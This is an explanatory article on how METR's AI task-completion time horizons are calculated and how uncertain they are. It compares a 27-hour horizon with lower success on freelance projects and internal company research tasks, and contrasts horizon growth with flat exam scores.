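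A time horizon measures the length of a task by how long a person needs for it, not by how long the model runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures. In its simplest form, the curve is

P = σ(b(log h − log t)),

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is 50%, and h is the time horizon. A horizon of 27 hours therefore means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks of that length. For a higher success rate, the tasks have to be shorter.

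The trend is more certain than the exact number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

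A tenfold increase in how long tasks take people does not always correspond to the same increase in difficulty for AI models. Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks hardly got more difficult for models as human time rose from 2 to 30 minutes. Progress from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

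The larger limitation is that METR's horizons come mostly from software work, and the 27-hour figure applies to tasks with checkable answers. Developers can train models intensively on such tasks because a program can check whether the model succeeded. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that work whose quality is harder to verify may not have improved as fast. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

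This helps reconcile a 27-hour horizon with a 16% success rate on freelance projects that typically take a person 11.5 hours. The projects in the Remote Labor Index come from so many fields that the time a person needs is a poor guide to how difficult a project is for a model. For example, a model may complete a well-specified programming task that would take a person a week but fail at an animation that would take an afternoon.

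Even in software and research, tasks from daily work seem harder than those in tests. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares such company data with forecasts based on METR's trend. He extrapolates that the best models in September could complete tasks that take a person 26.7 hours with 80% success. That is 133 times the length he estimates from OpenAI's internal data, which is about 12 minutes. The ratio is uncertain because the larger figure is extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index and some of the tasks that staff give to agents may be impossible. But the difference is too large to ignore, and OpenAI's 46% also suggests that daily work is harder.

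Exam scores could not have settled this dispute or shown the progress behind it. The best GPQA Diamond score rose by less than five points between November 2025 and September 2026. METR finds that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, a rate that would make them roughly seven times as long over the same ten months.
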